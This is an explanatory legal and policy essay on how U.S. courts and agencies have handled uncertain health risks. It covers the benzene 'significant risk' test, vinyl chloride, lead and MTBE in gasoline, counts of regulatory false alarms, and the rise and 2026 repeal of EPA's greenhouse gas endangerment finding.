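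Marshall had the better argument about the text, but Stevens's practical worry is harder to dismiss. A government list named 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively concluded that 269 of them were proven. Under its policy, OSHA would set the lowest feasible limit for each of the 269, however small the risk. OSHA itself had not applied this reasoning fully, since it excused employers from monitoring and medical examinations where benzene stayed below 0.5 ppm.

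#### The burden of proof and the illustrative odds

Powell did not join the part of Stevens's opinion that explains how an agency can meet the requirement, so this often-quoted passage had only three votes. It put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. OSHA had to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk was significant, but a risk could be significant even if any one worker was very unlikely to get leukemia.

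Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water has a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling gasoline vapors that are 2 percent benzene has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant, and called that decision largely a matter of policy.

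The risks in Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million, largely because one is for a single drink and the other is for regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 7,800, or about an eighth of the risk Stevens thought might be significant. If 225 million people drank that much, about one a day would die from it. A threshold probability therefore means little unless the agency also specifies the period of exposure, and it does not account for the number of people exposed.

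The same arithmetic casts doubt on the result in the benzene case. An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker each year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. Many of those workers breathed much less than 10 ppm, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low, made no finding about significance, and relied on its duty to choose the most protective feasible limit. It might instead have accepted the figure for the sake of argument and called the risk significant. It lost mainly because it had not made that finding, and the plurality expressly took no position on what the record could have supported.

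#### Room for caution

Stevens denied that OSHA would have to wait for deaths. The agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty or an exact probability. It could make cautious assumptions, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection", as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. He added that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit. The results would show whether its assumptions were right and might justify a stricter limit later.

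A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes how this distinction between collecting information and restricting exposure arose again over dust in cottonseed oil mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, both to protect the most susceptible and to find out how large the risk was. The Secretary of Labor applied the benzene test and found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

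### Marshall's objection

Marshall thought the plurality's requirement might stop OSHA from acting where the data were poorest. Good data on benzene take a long time to collect because leukemia appears anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and the delay is longer at low doses. Employers had also not adequately measured the air in earlier decades, and the federal limit of 10 ppm dated only from 1971. Nobody could therefore expect direct evidence on exposures between 1 and 10 ppm in the foreseeable future.

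Marshall argued that if the Court insisted on a number, OSHA would have to either do nothing or mislead the public with a figure derived from arbitrary assumptions. The industry witness had described his own data as lousy and his estimate as slightly better than a guess. Meanwhile, workers would continue to bear the risk. Congress could overrule the decision, but workers would then have to win again the protection Marshall thought they had won in 1970.

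The plurality answered in a footnote that a lack of data was not the only reason OSHA failed to estimate the risk. OSHA had dismissed the industry's estimate partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. This is a fair criticism of OSHA, but it does not help an agency that tries to estimate a risk and cannot.

Powell addressed that situation more directly, writing that if no known method can produce a reasonable estimate, OSHA may find a significant hazard from the weight of expert testimony and opinion. He voted against the benzene limit because he thought OSHA had not made its case, though he called the question close, and he had a separate objection about cost. Marshall observed that Powell and the four dissenters made five justices who would let OSHA regulate a risk that nobody can quantify. A majority thus rejected the strictest reading of the case, that an agency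 cannot act without a numerical estimate of the risk. Marshall thought OSHA might even be able to reissue the same limit if it reviewed the evidence and concluded, on cautious assumptions, that the risk was significant.

An early law review comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for OSHA. Six years after the ruling, the D.C. Circuit said in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* that benzene undisputedly poses significant health risks, but it did not say at what exposure. The industry witness estimated that six years of exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths. OSHA had thought that estimate far too optimistic, and Marshall argued that nobody could know the actual number.

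### Whether *Ethyl* used the same test

In *Ethyl*, EPA proposed "significant risk" as the test, and the companies wanted the court to require more. In the benzene case, OSHA thought it could regulate on a lesser showing, but the justices made significant risk the minimum. Neither court set a numerical threshold for it.

The two cases also differ in how sure the agency must be. In *Ethyl*, EPA needed only a rational basis in the record for its finding. OSHA's statute requires substantial evidence, and the benzene plurality added the more-likely-than-not burden. *Ethyl* expressly accepted a lower probability for a more severe possible harm, but Stevens offered no such scale in the benzene case, and both of his examples concerned death.

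The more-likely-than-not burden makes the most difference when nobody knows whether a hazard is real. Let *q* be the probability that an exposure is dangerous and *r* the risk to each person if it is, so that the expected risk is *q* × *r*. Consider two cases:

| Suspected hazard | *q* | *r* | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 |
| B | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 in 1,000 |

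Hazard A is five times as bad as hazard B on average. But if a one-in-a-thousand risk counts as significant, only B is more likely than not to present a significant risk. The asbestos fibers in Duluth's drinking water were like hazard A, because they might well have been harmless. Under *Ethyl*, an agency could probably regulate either hazard if it gave a rational explanation for its decision.

Stevens's allowance for cautious assumptions might let a court uphold the rule on hazard A. If reputable scientists believe the exposure is dangerous, the agency could perhaps assume that it is and calculate the risk on that basis. But the agency would then no longer have to show that the exposure is more likely than not to be dangerous, and Stevens did not explain how the allowance fits with that burden of proof. How strict the benzene test is in practice depends largely on whether a later court emphasizes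 the burden or the allowance.

The language of *Ethyl* gave regulators more room to act on risks that resist quantification than the facts of the case required. The D.C. Circuit did not ask how many people gasoline lead would injure, but EPA had rough figures on exposure. The benzene opinion required a risk to be "quantified sufficiently" for the Secretary to call it significant in an understandable way. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who joined that opinion, remarked that it was difficult to say precisely what this meant. EPA's lead record might well have met that requirement. The two tests are more likely to give different results when experts have good reason to fear a risk but no way to estimate its size. A minimum-risk requirement for AI capabilities presents the same difficulty.

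### Vinyl chloride and the two steps

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covered air pollutants likely to cause deaths or serious illness, and required EPA to limit their emissions with "an ample margin of safety." The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) concerned vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics and a strong carcinogen with no known safe dose. EPA thought the section could mean either banning all emissions, which might close the whole industry, or requiring the best available control technology. In 1976 it chose to require the technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent.

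EPA estimated that uncontrolled emissions caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants. The upper figure is a risk of about 1 in 3,300 per person over 70 years, and a 95 percent reduction would lower it to about 1 in 66,000. The benzene plurality had left agencies to judge risks of this size, but EPA never said whether it considered either one significant or safe.

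An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. EPA took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985. NRDC challenged the withdrawal. In November 1986, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that EPA's reliance on cost and feasibility was reasonable, according to ELR's summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986). Judge Robert Bork wrote the panel's opinion, and Justia's copy shows that Judge Wright dissented in part. Eleven judges then reheard the case and ruled against EPA in an opinion also written by Bork.

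NRDC had argued that if EPA could not identify a safe level, it had to set the limit at zero. Bork disagreed. He cited the benzene case to support his view that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and reasoned that a margin of safety would be meaningless if any uncertainty automatically led to a ban. A Senate bill had included a similar rule, prohibiting emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless the evidence showed that they were not hazardous, but the final Act left it out. NRDC's reading would have affected far more than the plastics industry, since EPA had said that a zero limit for all such pollutants would end steelmaking, oil refining and coal-fired power generation.

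The court objected just as strongly to EPA's method because the agency never determined whether the resulting level was safe. At oral argument, a judge asked about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 ppm. EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 ppm if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much for the reduction in risk. People breathing 99 ppm would almost certainly be harmed too, so EPA's view would allow a harmful limit to count as providing an "ample margin of safety."

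Bork divided the decision into two steps. EPA must first decide, from the health risk alone, what level of emissions is safe, meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable "in the world in which we live." If no level above zero is safe, the limit must be zero. EPA then lowers the limit further as a margin for what scientists do not know. It may consider feasibility only at this second step.

The second step matters because scientists often estimate cancer risks at low doses by drawing a straight line from the rate of disease at high doses down to zero. Such a line shows some risk at every dose, but Bork pointed out that this follows from arithmetic and may have no relationship to reality. He therefore wanted EPA to use judgment about the low end of the line instead of treating every positive number on it as a proven danger. The line can also underestimate the risk at low doses, as it would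 if risk rises fastest there. Marshall had noted in the benzene case that recent evidence suggested this was true of vinyl chloride itself.

St. Joe Minerals had unsuccessfully demanded a similar procedure in *Lead Industries*, but the two rulings can be reconciled. For lead, EPA had said what blood level was safe and what share of children it meant to protect, whereas for vinyl chloride it had made no judgment about health. Bork added in a footnote that EPA need not use two steps for every pollutant. If a statistical method removed enough of the uncertainty, EPA could use it to set a level that already included the margin of safety.

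The court did not tell EPA how to decide what risk is acceptable. Travis and Hattemer-Frey (1988), in *Determining an acceptable level of risk*, read the decision as an order to identify an acceptable level for airborne carcinogens. Marchant and Danzeisen (1989), in *"Acceptable" Risk for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, reported that EPA responded by trying to define acceptable risk explicitly for the first time, and proposed four approaches. The agency had regulated these pollutants for more than a decade without such a definition, and the ruling at least forced it to address the question publicly.

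### Whether Congress must say how much is too much

If "significant" and "acceptable" have no fixed meaning, a statute that uses them leaves a major decision to officials. The benzene plurality suggested that OSHA's Act might be unconstitutional without a minimum-risk requirement, because Congress would have delegated its legislative power with too few limits. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote against the benzene limit, went further and would have struck down the toxics provision for substances with no known or feasible safe level. He reasoned that Congress had avoided the hard choice about how much risk workers should bear.

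The Supreme Court returned to this problem in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a challenge to new air quality standards for ozone and fine particles. Both pollutants do some harm at any concentration. The D.C. Circuit had held that EPA's interpretation of section 109 violated the Constitution because it gave no definite criterion for deciding how much harm is too much. All nine justices rejected that conclusion. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", and must give substantial guidance for rules that affect the whole economy, but does not have to specify how much harm is too much. The Court had already upheld a law that let the Attorney General restrict a drug to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", without requiring Congress to say how imminent or how hazardous.

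This weakens the constitutional argument for reading a minimum-risk requirement into a vague statute, but it does not remove the requirement from OSHA's Act, because the plurality also relied on the word "safe" there. Scalia added that the intelligible principle must be in the statute itself, and that an agency cannot make up for its absence by adopting limits of its own. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that an intelligible principle is always enough, because he thought some decisions may be too significant for Congress to delegate at all.

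Scalia found the guidance for air quality standards in the word "requisite". Standards must be requisite to protect public health, which he read as "not lower or higher than is necessary". EPA can therefore break the law by being too strict as well as too lax. This is compatible with *Lead Industries*, in which Wright told EPA to err on the side of protection, because the necessary protection already includes an adequate margin of safety.

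If a pollutant does harm at every concentration, however, EPA cannot derive a limit from the word "requisite" until someone has decided which risks the public should tolerate. Justice Stephen Breyer addressed this in a separate opinion that drew on both the benzene and the vinyl chloride rulings. He thought EPA could consider how severe the effects are, how many people they reach, how uncertain the estimates are and what risks people ordinarily accept in similar circumstances. He observed that people call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would consider unsafe in drinking water.

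## What later evidence showed about lead and its replacement

When EPA ordered the first cuts in gasoline lead, researchers had no unexposed population to compare with everyone else. The cuts let them see instead whether people's blood lead levels fell as refiners used less lead.

### Blood lead fell with gasoline lead

The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II), a federal survey, happened to run during the early years of the phase-down. Between 1976 and 1980, its staff tested the blood of a nationally representative sample of 9,832 people, according to a journal abstract reprinted by LEAD Action News. The D.C. Circuit described the results in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). Over those years, refiners cut their use of lead from 105,000 tons per six months to 50,000, and average blood lead fell from 16 µg/dl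 to less than 10. The share of young children at 30 µg/dl or above dropped from 4.65 percent in 1976–1978 to 2.07 percent in 1978–1980.

The survey tested different people at different times, so the average might have fallen because later participants lived in cleaner places or were better off. A 1983 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* put the decline at 37 percent, or 5.4 µg/dl, from February 1976 to February 1980, slightly less than the court's figures imply. The decline remained after adjustment for race, sex, age, income, region, season and degree of urbanization, and the analysis found no sign that laboratory error or the survey's design had produced it.

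Those checks make a sampling fluke unlikely, but they don't identify the cause, since any two quantities that decline over the same four years will be correlated. The seasonal pattern is better evidence that gasoline was the cause. Refiners used the most lead each summer, and blood lead peaked each summer too, whereas exposure to lead from paint and food stayed roughly constant all year. Billick, Curran and Shier (1980), in *Relation of pediatric blood lead levels to lead in gasoline*, had also found a strong association between the two among New York City children from 1970 to 1976, mostly before the national survey began. Any rival explanation would need another source of lead that rose every summer and fell sharply in the late 1970s, and the D.C. Circuit found none in the record.

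The effect also looks larger than EPA's main argument in 1973 suggested. If blood lead falls in proportion to gasoline lead, and removing 55,000 tons lowered the average by about 6 µg/dl, the remaining 50,000 tons would account for another 5 or 6. Gasoline would then have supplied about 70 percent of the lead in Americans' blood in 1976. This extrapolation is crude, and other sources may also have declined a little. In the isotope experiment, by contrast, inhaled lead made up only 28 percent of the lead in a man's blood. Much of the difference probably came from exhaust lead that people swallowed after it had settled on dust, soil and food. In 1973 EPA had offered the dust route only as a hypothesis, and Judge Wilkey had doubted it.

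EPA's health rule was only one cause of the decline. Cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded gasoline, and Oren points out that this alone would eventually have ended the use of lead as an additive. The health rule mattered during the transition, when older cars were still burning leaded fuel. The survey supports EPA's belief that people were absorbing lead from exhaust, but it cannot show how much the rule alone reduced that absorption.

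### *Small Refiner* and the end of leaded gasoline

In February 1982 EPA asked for comments on whether to relax its limit on gasoline lead. All 60 independent health professionals and all 32 state and local governments that responded opposed relaxing it, and EPA tightened the limit instead.

The old limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon was an average across a refiner's leaded and unleaded gasoline, so refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon as drivers bought more unleaded fuel. A refiner whose output was one-quarter leaded could use 2 grams per leaded gallon. The new limit was 1.10 grams per leaded gallon, whatever the refiner's mix. EPA expected lead use in 1990 to be 58 percent lower than under the old formula.

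A group of small refiners sued. Judge Patricia Wald wrote the opinion for a panel that included Wilkey, the author of the main dissent in *Ethyl*. She contrasted the "significant risk" of 1973 with the "compelling evidence" now available that gasoline lead was a major cause of lead poisoning in young children. She wrote that this evidence would justify banning lead from gasoline entirely. The court upheld the 1.10 limit but struck down a temporary limit for small refiners, because EPA had given too little notice of it and had not shown that those refiners could meet it at reasonable cost.

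Wald also put a condition on the freedom that *Ethyl* had given EPA. The court held that the agency may act on uncertain evidence but must first "make a reasonable effort to develop the facts." EPA had argued that it could regulate small refiners, most of them rural, because they might be sending leaded gasoline to cities by pipeline, but it had not found out whether they were. It won the point only because the refiners' own figures implied that at least 39 percent of their output went to urban areas. This is a useful limit on precaution, because EPA could have learned where the gasoline went by asking, whereas nobody in 1973 could have measured a lifetime's exposure to exhaust.

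The evidence of harm was much stronger, but it did not establish how strict EPA's limit should be. EPA never explained why 1.10 grams was the right limit for health. The court called this omission "sloppy", but Wald upheld the number for reasons of feasibility, fairness and efficiency. EPA cut the limit to 0.1 grams per leaded gallon at the start of 1986. Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from the start of 1996, though some aviation fuel still contains lead.

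### The safe level kept falling

Over the same decades, scientists found harm at lower and lower exposures. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, list the levels that federal health officials have used to interpret children's blood tests:

| Year | Blood lead level (µg/dl) | What the level marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 | Not stated |
| 1970 | 40 | Above-normal absorption |
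| 1975 | 30 | Above-normal absorption |
| 1978 | 30 | Elevated blood lead |
| 1985 | 25 | Elevated blood lead |
| 1991 | 10 | Level of concern |
| 2012 | 5 | Population reference value |
| 2021 | 3.5 | Population reference value |

The last two rows are reference values, unlike the others. A reference value is the blood lead level that 97.5 percent of American children aged one to five fall below, and CDC uses it to find the most exposed children. It fell from 5 to 3.5 µg/dl because children's blood contained less lead, and it would fall again if exposure did, even without new research on harm. Average blood lead in this age group declined from 15.2 µg/dl in 1976–1980 to 0.83 in 2011–2016.

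CDC states that no safe blood lead level has been identified and that its reference value, still 3.5 µg/dl in late 2026, is not a threshold for toxicity. *Testing a lead take-home intervention in the homes of lead-exposed construction workers* (Peters, 2026) applied that value to nine Boston-area households and found two children above it. The highest reading among the children was 27.1 µg/dl, which EPA would have counted as safe in 1978.

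By 1991 the government's level of concern was 10. If the country had exactly met EPA's 1978 target of 15 µg/dl for the average child, with the spread that EPA assumed, about 94 percent of children would have been above 10. Nor could EPA have repaired its calculation by substituting the new number. Starting from 10 instead of 30 gives a target average of

10 ÷ 1.966 ≈ 5.1 µg/dl,

which is less than the 12 that EPA attributed to sources other than air. No air standard, however strict, would have been enough.

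The lead industry had told the court that a blood lead level of 30 µg/dl was too cautious a limit, when in fact it was too high. EPA's safety margins covered variation among children and some uncertainty about lead's early effects, but they were far too small to make up for the mistaken starting point. By the time of *Small Refiner*, one study had already found a seven-point IQ difference between children with levels at or below 12 µg/dl and those at or above 13. EPA called such findings suggestive and put off choosing a new safe level.

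Although the Clean Air Act calls for a review of each air quality standard every five years, EPA left the lead standard alone for three decades. When it finally revised it in 2008, it considered some 6,000 studies and concluded that there was no recognized safe level of lead in children's blood. As the D.C. Circuit (2010) explained when it upheld the new standard, EPA stopped looking for an acceptable blood lead level and asked how much lead in air reduces children's IQ. It assumed that each microgram of lead in a cubic meter of air adds 7 µg/dl to a child's blood, compared with 2 in the 1978 calculation, and that each µg/dl costs 1.75 IQ points. At the new limit of 0.15 µg/m³, the average loss among children exposed at that level would be

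0.15 × 7 × 1.75 ≈ 1.8 points.

In 1978, EPA could present its lead standard as keeping nearly all children safe. Later, without a safe level, it had to say how much harm it would accept, and it decided that the IQ loss should not exceed about two points.

### MTBE and the replacement finding

Refiners who took lead out of gasoline needed another source of octane. One was methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), a cheap compound that reduces some exhaust pollutants but dissolves easily in water. McGarity reports in *MTBE*, a 2004 law review article, that it leaked from underground tanks at service stations, traveled through groundwater faster than other components of gasoline and broke down more slowly. In 1995 Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in wells that supplied half the city's drinking water, and later had to close them. In 1999 a panel appointed by EPA reported that 5 to 10 percent of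 community water supplies in areas that used a lot of MTBE contained detectable amounts of it. By 2004 sixteen states had banned it from gasoline.

It is unclear how much MTBE harmed people. It causes cancer in rats and mice, but as of early 2000 nobody had published a study of the health effects of drinking it. Some people can taste it at 2 µg per liter, which makes water undrinkable at a concentration not known to be dangerous. The industry argued that the taste protected consumers and pointed out that only 1.9 percent of California's public water systems had measurable amounts of MTBE.

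The lead phase-down was only partly responsible for refiners' use of MTBE. McGarity thinks they would almost certainly not have adopted it to raise octane if they could have kept using lead. But they later used far more of it to add oxygen to gasoline, which air pollution laws required in the most polluted areas. By the time he wrote, less than 5 percent of MTBE production went to raising octane.

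The Act's replacement finding, which EPA made in 1973, could not have identified the problem with MTBE. EPA compared lead with aromatic hydrocarbons because refiners planned to use those, and the American industry had not yet identified MTBE as a substitute. The Act also refers to a replacement's "emissions", a word that fits exhaust much better than a leaking tank. Even if an official had foreseen the leaks, MTBE would have failed the test only if it was at least as dangerous as lead, which it probably wasn't.

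EPA had a better opportunity in 1979, when the oil company ARCO applied to sell gasoline containing up to 7 percent MTBE. By then the Act required a waiver for new additives, but the test was whether the additive would damage emission controls. MTBE would not, so EPA had to approve it and did not consider groundwater. An ARCO engineer later testified that any chemical engineer could have worked out that MTBE would dissolve and spread.

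EPA could still have ordered tests. Within a year of its first American production, MTBE had turned up in major gasoline leaks in New Jersey and Maryland. At a meeting in December 1986, an EPA official brought up the risk to groundwater and said that about 30 percent of more than 700,000 petroleum tanks leaked. ARCO answered that there was little cause for concern. In 1988, EPA reached an agreement with five oil companies that provided for studies of inhaled MTBE but very little on swallowing it, and no environmental testing. McGarity's account of what the companies knew relies heavily on exhibits and depositions from a lawsuit against them, but the terms of the waiver and the testing agreement are public record.

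A single comparison made before a restriction takes effect can cover only the substitutes people have already thought of. To identify the problem with MTBE, the law would have had to require a new comparison, covering water as well as air, when refiners chose a different additive. This doesn't make leaded gasoline look better in retrospect, because refiners could have raised octane by reworking their plants to make more aromatics, though at greater expense.

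### Counting false alarms

Lead turned out to be more harmful than EPA feared, but this does not show that "significant risk" is a good threshold for acting. Even if most findings of significant risk were mistaken, a few would prove correct, and people would remember those. Judging the threshold would require knowing how often regulators who apply it are wrong.

The best-known collection of cases does not show how often early warnings turn out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes asbestos, radiation, ozone-destroying chemicals and eleven other "well-known hazards" on which governments acted too slowly. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. A commentary by Cambridge Network, a British business network, notes that these were cases in which later evidence justified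 action. If governments had received 1,000 warnings and only 14 were right, a book about those 14 would still make early warnings look reliable.

In the agency's 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They used a count first published in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). For that paper, the researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false positive. They accepted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the risk did not exist.

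Four cases passed:

- the U.S. Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted in case a blight returned
- the 1976 program to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu
- the warning label that the U.S. required on saccharin, a sweetener, in 1977
- the Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation

About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled. In most of the others, governments had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about side effects of the remedy.

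Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but their count does not support this. The 88 cases are accusations, most of them taken from a handful of critics' books, so four out of 88 measures how often those critics were right, not what share of precautionary rules were mistakes. Hansen and Tickner also did not count false negatives by the same method. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, the four false positives could become more than thirty.

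Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out the more common complaint, that governments spend too much on risks that are real but small. They classified acid rain, which critics had called a false alarm, as a real risk because a federal research program found damage to certain sensitive forests, mainly high-elevation spruce and fir. That finding refutes the claim that acid rain was harmless, but it does not show whether the controls were worth their cost. The study still shows that many of the false alarms critics cite were real risks or never led to regulation.

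Even a confirmed false positive may have been a sensible decision. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919, and one of them died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccine production. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was the cheaper gamble at any probability of an epidemic above

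135 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 3.5 percent.

That figure is too low, because no vaccination program prevents every case and this one caused some deaths. But the experts had reasons to put the probability well above that figure. One was that, as far as they knew, every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic.

The epidemic never came, and 40 million people were vaccinated unnecessarily. One member of CDC's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have avoided the deaths from vaccination, but it would have been dangerous if the virus had spread quickly. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the major outbreaks began.

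## Greenhouse gases: how a reworded endangerment test has been used and contested

In August 1977, less than a year and a half after *Ethyl*, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and put nearly the same test into several of its sections. These sections allow, and in some cases require, EPA to act on air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare." The test applies when EPA lists pollutants for air quality standards and when it regulates factories, new vehicles, fuels and aircraft engines.

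The House committee that proposed the wording said in its report that it agreed with the full D.C. Circuit in *Ethyl* and wanted the court's reading to apply to the Act's other health provisions. The Administrator was to assess risks rather than wait for proof of actual harm. He was also to take account of unusually sensitive people, gaps in the data, and the combined effect of all sources.

Section 211, the basis for the gasoline rule, shows the change most clearly:

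| 1970 | Since 1977 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | "in the judgment of the Administrator" | Treats the decision as a matter of judgment, which the companies had denied |
| No equivalent | "causes, or contributes" | Lets EPA regulate one source among several; Ethyl had argued that its product must be dangerous "in and of itself" |
| "will" | "may" | Removes the word that Ethyl had read as a demand for more certainty |
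| No equivalent | "reasonably" | Requires reasons, which excludes guesses |
| No equivalent | "be anticipated to" | Lets EPA act on a forecast |
| "endanger" | "endanger" | Still refers to a risk of harm, not to harm itself |

Read literally, the new test allows for uncertainty twice, because a danger is only a chance of harm and EPA need only anticipate the danger. An official who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an exposure is dangerous could hardly say that it "will endanger" anyone, but might say that he reasonably anticipates a danger. The phrase sets no minimum probability, so the word "reasonably" has to exclude remote dangers.

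Most of this was already law under *Ethyl*, but that was a five-to-four decision that a later court could have overruled. In 1977 Congress wrote the precaution into the statute.

### *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the 2009 finding

In 1999, nineteen environmental organizations asked EPA to regulate carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases from new vehicles under section 202. EPA refused in 2003. It said these gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act, and that regulating them would be bad policy anyway because it would conflict with fuel economy rules and with President Bush's preference for voluntary measures and international negotiation.

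The Supreme Court rejected both reasons by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It read the Act's definition of an air pollutant to include "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". It also held that EPA's decision under section 202 had to depend on whether emissions endanger people, not on whether regulating them suited the President's plans. EPA could decline to regulate if it found no danger or if the science was too uncertain for it to form a judgment, but not merely because some uncertainty remained. The Court did not decide whether EPA had to find that greenhouse gases endanger people.

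The deference in *Ethyl* would have protected EPA's refusal to regulate as well as its decision to issue a rule. *Massachusetts* reduced that protection under section 202 by limiting the reasons EPA may give for refusing. An Administrator can still decline to regulate because the evidence is too thin, but must base that judgment on the evidence itself.

EPA found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It relied on existing assessments, which summarize thousands of studies, and did no new climate research. The assessments came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, and from American scientific institutions. The IPCC had concluded that human emissions "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, meaning a probability above 90 percent.

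EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which repealed the finding, gives a hostile but detailed account of the rest. The IPCC projected that average global temperature would rise by 1.8 to 4°C by 2100, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 6.4°C. In the finding, EPA expected the warming to bring more heat waves, more ozone smog and more extreme weather. It considered rising seas and damage to water resources its strongest evidence of harm to welfare. It acknowledged that none of the health effects came from direct exposure to the gases. It left out how far people might adapt because it could not predict that, and conceded that actual conditions might therefore differ from its assessment.

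EPA then had to find that vehicles contribute to the danger. American vehicles emitted 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases each year. EPA admitted that it would usually expect a larger share from a source of local pollution, but argued that if every small contributor were exempt, nobody would be responsible for the total. The D.C. Circuit had used similar reasoning when it let EPA add up the sources of lead. Still, the 2009 finding went further than *Ethyl*, in which exhaust was the main source of lead in the air and the court declined to treat a trace source as a danger.

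### How the D.C. Circuit treated uncertainty

States and industry groups challenged EPA's endangerment finding, arguing that climate science was too uncertain. A D.C. Circuit panel unanimously upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). Citing *Ethyl*, the court replied that EPA does not need step-by-step proof when a statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of science. It reasoned that if EPA had to wait for certainty, it could only react to harm, when Congress had told it to prevent harm.

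The challengers also wanted EPA to say how much risk or warming would count as a danger. The court, again citing *Ethyl*, refused to require a number because danger depends on probability and severity together. It accepted EPA's use of other bodies' assessments because agencies ordinarily reach scientific judgments by reviewing existing research. It also held that EPA was right to ignore the consequences of regulating, because they had no bearing on whether the gases were dangerous.

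The decision is the fullest modern application of *Ethyl*, but the court did not have to decide how little evidence the 1977 wording allows. A 90 percent probability that emissions cause warming would satisfy even the more-likely-than-not burden that three justices proposed in the benzene case. The serious uncertainty was about how large the effects would be and where they would occur. Nobody has yet asked a court to uphold a greenhouse gas rule on evidence as mixed as the evidence on gasoline lead.

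The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to deal with the effects of "poisoned air on human beings and their local environs". The Supreme Court then reviewed only EPA's new permit requirements for factories and other fixed sources, which left the endangerment finding in place. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), it held that "air pollutant" need not mean the same thing in every section of the Act, and that EPA could not require a permit solely because a source emitted greenhouse gases. EPA had set its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2010, and *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), a Harvard paper on the repeal, notes that the agency issued and amended such standards many times afterwards.

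### The repeal and its grounds

Under Administrator Lee Zeldin, EPA proposed to repeal the finding on July 29, 2025, and finalized the repeal on February 12, 2026. The repeal took effect on April 20 and removed every greenhouse gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines, including those for vehicles already built. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a summary page, estimates that this will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion, though the agency did not base the repeal on its cost analysis. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the repeal left in place greenhouse gas rules for power plants, aircraft, and oil and gas operations, but EPA could use much of the same reasoning against them.

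The proposal had included scientific and practical grounds as well as legal ones. EPA kept only some of them:

| Ground | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Air pollution" in section 202 means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | Legal | Adopted |
| EPA must make the finding and set the standards together | Legal | Adopted |
| EPA must show that vehicles contribute to the danger itself, in a single causal chain | Legal | Adopted |
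| Congress did not clearly authorize EPA to decide the country's climate policy | Legal | Adopted |
| Vehicle standards are futile because they hardly affect the climate | Legal conclusion drawn from modeling | Adopted |
| The 2009 finding was scientifically unsound | Scientific | Dropped |
| No available technology would make a measurable difference | Technical | Dropped |
| Higher prices keep older, dirtier cars on the road | Economic | Dropped |

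The repeal contains no finding that greenhouse gases are safe. EPA says the Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 science but has no authority under section 202 to resolve them. Commenters had written more about the science than about anything else, and the National Academies had submitted a new report on it.

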